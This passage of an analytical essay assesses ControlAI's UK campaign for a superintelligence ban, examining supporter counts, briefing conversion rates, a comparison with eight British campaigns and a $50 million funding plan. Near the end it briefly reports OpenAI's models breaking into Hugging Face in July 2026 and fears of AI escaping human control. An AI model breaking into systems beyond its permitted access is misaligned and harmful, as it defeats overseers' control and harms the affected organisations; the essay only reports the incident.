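| Early November 2025 | 85 | ControlAI |
| 11 November 2025 | 90 | ControlAI |
| 11 December 2025 | More than 100 | ControlAI, reported by California Insider |
| February 2026 | 112 | Alfour |
| April 2026 | 120 | Miotti and colleagues |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 | lgonza and co-author |
| 30 July 2026 | More than 125 | Ahmed |
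| August 2026 | More than 125 | ControlAI |

Growth in the number of supporters seems to have slowed. The group gained 22 between 11 November and late February, and 13 in the next ten weeks. Few seem to have joined after that, since the group still described the total as "more than 125" in August. It may have turned its attention to the kill-switch amendment and the bill, or it may already have won over the lawmakers who were easiest to convince.

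Of the 125, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. The names on ControlAI's statement page that month fit this description. The page listed 120 people (44 MPs, 44 peers and 32 devolved members), excluding a duplicate entry for the MP Kim Johnson. The 44 MPs are just under 7% of the House of Commons. Of the devolved members, 25 sat in Scotland or Wales, which held elections on 7 May, so some may no longer be lawmakers.

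### Why the conversion rate looks too low

ControlAI says about half of the UK lawmakers it briefs go on to support the campaign, but Alfour's February figures of 112 supporters and a little over 150 briefings suggest about three quarters.

The two figures measure different things. According to lgonza and the co-author, the exact rate is about 48.5%, and it covers only lawmakers who did not already support the campaign when their meeting began. It leaves out anyone who signed by email without a meeting, or who signed in person before the briefing started. The total of supporters includes all of these people. By May the group had held a little over 160 meetings, which allows a rough estimate:

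supporters won in meetings ≈ 0.485 × 160 ≈ 78

supporters who signed in other ways ≈ 125 − 78 = 47

More than a third of the supporters probably signed without being persuaded by a briefing. The share could be higher, because some of the 160 meetings may have been with existing supporters. By the study's estimate, emails from the public account for only five to ten of these signatures. Some of the other supporters may have already known the group. At least seven supporters, including Lord Clement-Jones, Baroness Kidron and John McDonnell, had also signed its deepfake statement.

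ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* mentions over 200 briefed parliamentarians and more than 110 UK supporters. Dividing the second figure by the first gives about half, which is the right rate, but the calculation is flawed because the 200 include lawmakers in other countries. By March 2026 the group had briefed 279 lawmakers, of whom more than 100 were in Canada and Germany and 18 were in the US Congress. That leaves about 160 in the UK, in line with the number of meetings.

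The success rate does not seem to have differed much between the chambers. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez wrote that just over a third of the people she briefed up to May 2025 were MPs, a similar share were peers and just under a third came from the devolved legislatures. The supporters split in nearly the same proportions.

### The comparison with eight British campaigns

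A 2026 study by lgonza and a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum is the most detailed assessment of the campaign, but it is not independent. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI also supplied much of the data and commented on a draft. The writers disclosed all this and invited criticism. They concluded that giving ControlAI more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence.

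The study covers eight well-known and fairly successful campaigns. It divides the number of lawmakers each had recruited by the time it took, then by the number of staff who worked on Parliament. ControlAI's 125 supporters in 16 months come to about 94 a year, or 31 for each of its roughly three parliamentary staff. Two of the eight did not recruit members of any parliament. Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up local councillors. The study gives no separate rates for MPs, but most of them can be worked out from its figures.

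| Campaign and cause | Lawmakers | Period | Per year | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, superintelligence | 125 | 16 months | 94 | About 35 |
| Big Ask, a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 118 |
| People's Pledge, an EU referendum | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 87 |
| Zero Hour, a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 35 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, against net-zero policies | About 50 | 3 years | 17 | Not given |
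| Conservative Environment Network | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 9 | 9 |
| Results UK, international development | 375 | 40 years | 9 | Not given |

The writers consider Zero Hour the campaign most similar to ControlAI, and on their measure ControlAI recruited lawmakers twice as fast. The two campaigns recruited MPs equally fast, so ControlAI's lead comes from peers and members of the devolved legislatures, who have much less power over UK law. ControlAI's advantage in efficiency is also uncertain, because Zero Hour had one or two parliamentary staff and so recruited between 22 and 45 lawmakers a year per staff member, a range that includes ControlAI's 31.

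Annual averages favour young campaigns, which can start with the most sympathetic lawmakers. Dividing a 40-year-old charity's current membership by 40 is a poor measure of how fast it could recruit. ControlAI's average is already falling. If it still had about 125 supporters in August 2026, its average since December 2024 had dropped to about 75 a year.

The study's figure for ControlAI's parliamentary support is probably wrong. The study puts it at about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, compared with the 6.8% of councillors who signed the Palestine pledge. But 125 is 8.9% of about 1,400, which is roughly the size of the Commons and Lords together. The calculation seems to count supporters from the devolved legislatures without including those legislatures' members in the total. For Westminster alone, the figure is 93 out of about 1,400, or 6.6%.

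A more serious problem is the claim that ControlAI started with "zero contacts" and none of six advantages that other campaigns had, such as prior relationships. By the end of 2024, the group had already run a deepfake campaign with more than 60 supporters in the UK's legislatures, one of whom had thanked it in a House of Lords debate. The writers also count existing public support as an advantage for the People's Pledge, because 61% of people wanted a referendum before that campaign began. But ControlAI's own poll had found 60% support for a treaty banning smarter-than-human AI a year before its campaign started.

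Even so, the comparison shows that ControlAI recruited quickly for a small group. The other campaigns were chosen partly because they had done well, and most worked on subjects that politicians already knew. ControlAI's support is also spread across the parties. The Conservative Environment Network, which recruited from only one party, fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election.

The writers consider ControlAI's request demanding because signing is public and the subject is technical and somewhat controversial. That may be right for a Conservative, but a Labour MP who signed was asking the government to keep a promise in the party's own manifesto.

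The study acknowledges that it cannot show whether the signatures affected policy. It also cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the people using it, or show what the lawmakers would have done without a briefing. Its conclusion on this last point is too strong. It argues that ControlAI was clearly the main reason UK politicians spoke out so strongly about extinction, because politicians elsewhere had not. But the UK had also hosted the Bletchley Park summit and set up the first government institute for testing advanced AI, and either could have made its politicians more receptive.

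The study does help explain why so many signatures have led to little policy. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, UK ministers held at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with the industry, and about one with ControlAI. The technology department held 314 of the industry meetings and none with ControlAI. The study acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because ControlAI had chosen to concentrate on backbenchers. But ministers decide government policy, and *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that in October 2026 they still could not agree on how far AI rules should go or which risks they should cover.

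### The critic who counted MPs

The LessWrong reader who counted 35 MPs among the 112 supporters in February 2026 was a sceptic and mentioned no tie to ControlAI. His count was probably slightly low, since the list had 44 MPs by May but only about eight more supporters in total. Of the five MPs he looked up, only Ben Lake had spoken about superintelligence. For the others he found either nothing or comments on deepfakes, sexualised images and the effect of data centres on the climate. He guessed that no MP ranked the risk of an AI takeover among their top five issues, and said he would be glad to learn otherwise.

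He cited the motion with 33 signatures, from 3 February, to show that it is not very hard to get that many MPs to sign something against AI. He may have meant a Commons text of the same date, in TheyWorkForYou's *House of Commons* (2026). That text calls for strong AI regulation after the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images, and it does not rely on the risk of extinction. If so, it supports his suspicion that many MPs will sign a call to regulate AI for reasons unrelated to superintelligence.

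Alfour replied that his essay was about experts who had misjudged politicians, not a report on the group's effectiveness. He added that the critic had overlooked more than 150 briefings and two debates in the House of Lords. The critic apologised for forgetting the debates, but answered that briefings show how hard a group has worked and that the Lords debate several subjects every working day. He thought Alfour needed stronger evidence that his own approach worked better if he was going to accuse other organisations of avoiding the issue.

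The critic was right about that, because 112 signatures cannot show that briefings do more good than other work, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour. Alfour was also right on his narrower point, since over a hundred politicians had signed a text that mentions extinction in its first sentence.

Other readers were more positive. The head of CeSIA, a French organisation that also works to raise awareness of AI risk, called the result impressive. Another reader had considered this kind of campaign a desperate last resort and now thought it less of a long shot. A third wrote that ControlAI might be ten times short of success but was far from hopeless. One asked whether ten times the money and staff could win over 350 MPs, a majority of the Commons. The slower growth since May suggests that winning a majority would not be that simple.

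Some later evidence also counts against the critic. By April the group had counted 21 public declarations by UK lawmakers it had briefed. In September, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister in support of Sobel's bill. According to Stan, they included 15 former ministers and Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service. The letter asked for the ban itself, so its signatures are much better evidence of what lawmakers want than those on the campaign statement, but they do not show how much effort each signatory is willing to put in.

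### The $50 million plan

In their April 2026 post, Miotti and colleagues put the odds of an international ban at 10% with funding of $50 million a year. They called the $50 million a very rough estimate and said the right figure could be anywhere from $30 million to $80 million.

Under the group's spending plans, the money would pay for about 18 people to brief the US Congress, who could cover all of it in three to six months, and about six to brief state legislators. The group would match its UK work in every other G7 country and in the EU's institutions. About $16 million would go on advertising. At a typical price of $9 per thousand views, that buys about 1.8 billion views, but prices vary widely and the total could be anywhere from 700 million to 5.3 billion. The group also hopes to grow from 180,000 supporters to 2 million within a year. At the current response rate of 2%, each appeal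 would then produce about 40,000 messages to lawmakers.

The odds have much less behind them. In a footnote, Miotti and colleagues say that they produced them "mostly by gut feeling" while considering six conditions:

1. ControlAI keeps a good internal culture while growing extremely fast.
2. Its lower estimates hold, for example of how many views a dollar buys.
3. The approach works at this scale, and the group can keep raising the money if it needs more than a year.
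4. Superintelligence becomes one of the ten most prominent issues in the US and two or three other major countries.
5. Governments that support a ban understand the reason for it well enough to act effectively.
6. An international ban follows, and either the US, China and other major powers join, or the countries that do are strong enough to deter the rest.

If all six have to come true, the overall chance is the product of the six separate chances, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions have been met. For the product to be 10%, they have to average about 68%:

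0.68 × 0.68 × 0.68 × 0.68 × 0.68 × 0.68 ≈ 0.10

If the last condition, the ban itself, instead has only a 20% chance even after the other five are met, those five would have to average 87%. That seems too high for the fourth, since $16 million is a tiny advertising budget by the standards of US politics. Miotti and colleagues themselves put Donald Trump's 2024 campaign at more than $425 million. They can calculate how many meetings and advertisements a budget will buy, but they offer no calculation of how those would lead to a treaty.

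Their main reason for optimism is that almost nobody wants to die, so a campaign about extinction should meet less opposition than one about abortion or marijuana, on which American campaigners spend hundreds of millions of dollars. This underestimates opposition from companies and governments that expect to gain from more powerful AI and do not believe it will kill everyone. The 530 ministerial meetings are a sign of how much access the industry already has.

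One LessWrong reader objected that the gut-feeling footnote was the only argument for the 10%. Another answered that people on the forum often use such numbers to state how confident they are. A third thought that anyone who publishes a probability should explain why it isn't, say, much smaller. The second reader's defence is partly fair, since the number helps a donor understand what Miotti and colleagues believe, and they were open about where it came from. But the number gives a donor who doesn't already share that belief no reason to adopt it.

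Even on ControlAI's own estimate, each dollar becomes much less effective as the budget grows. The first $50 million would buy ten percentage points, at $5 million each, and the next $450 million would buy another 20, at $22.5 million each.

### The early campaigns and the later one

The Bletchley Park and EU campaigns produced polls and press coverage, but no result that public documents trace to ControlAI. The deepfake campaign did produce such a result, and it is the fairest comparison with the superintelligence campaign because both asked lawmakers to sign a short public statement.

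| | Deepfakes | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2023 to June 2024 | November 2024 to May 2026 |
| Length | About 7 months | About 18 months |
| Supporters named on the website | 63 | 120 |
| MPs among them | 41 | 44 |
| Supporters per month | 9 | About 7 |
| Proposed legislation | Amendments debated in the House of Lords | A Commons amendment, then a bill in September 2026 |

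The later campaign has nearly twice as many supporters, but it took more than twice as long to recruit them. It needed 18 months to gain about as many MPs as the deepfake campaign gained in seven. The change of focus therefore did not speed up recruitment, and the larger total mostly reflects more time. But deepfakes were an easier subject, since 86% of the public favoured a ban. Most of the lawmakers had reportedly never discussed extinction, so recruiting them almost as fast probably took a better method or more staff.

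Alfour says that new funding made the long campaign possible, so the later results depended on it. Without budgets for both periods, outsiders cannot tell whether ControlAI now achieves more per pound.

The change of focus better explains the substance of what the later campaign achieved. More work on deepfakes is unlikely to have led to two House of Lords debates on superintelligence, 21 declarations and a bill to ban it. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, ControlAI credits its sustained contact with parliamentarians for the growing number who speak openly about a ban. This is believable for the period up to early 2026, because few other organisations were systematically making the case for a ban to parliamentarians.

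News about AI became a stronger rival explanation later in the year. The campaign had 125 supporters before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the break-in cannot explain that number, but it may well explain some of the support for the September bill and letter. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, connected the British and American bills with growing fears of AI systems escaping human control. Baroness Berger told Ahmed that the attack should lead to urgent action. ControlAI had the bill and a list of sympathetic lawmakers ready when the news broke, which gave those lawmakers a reason to ask for more than they had signed up to.
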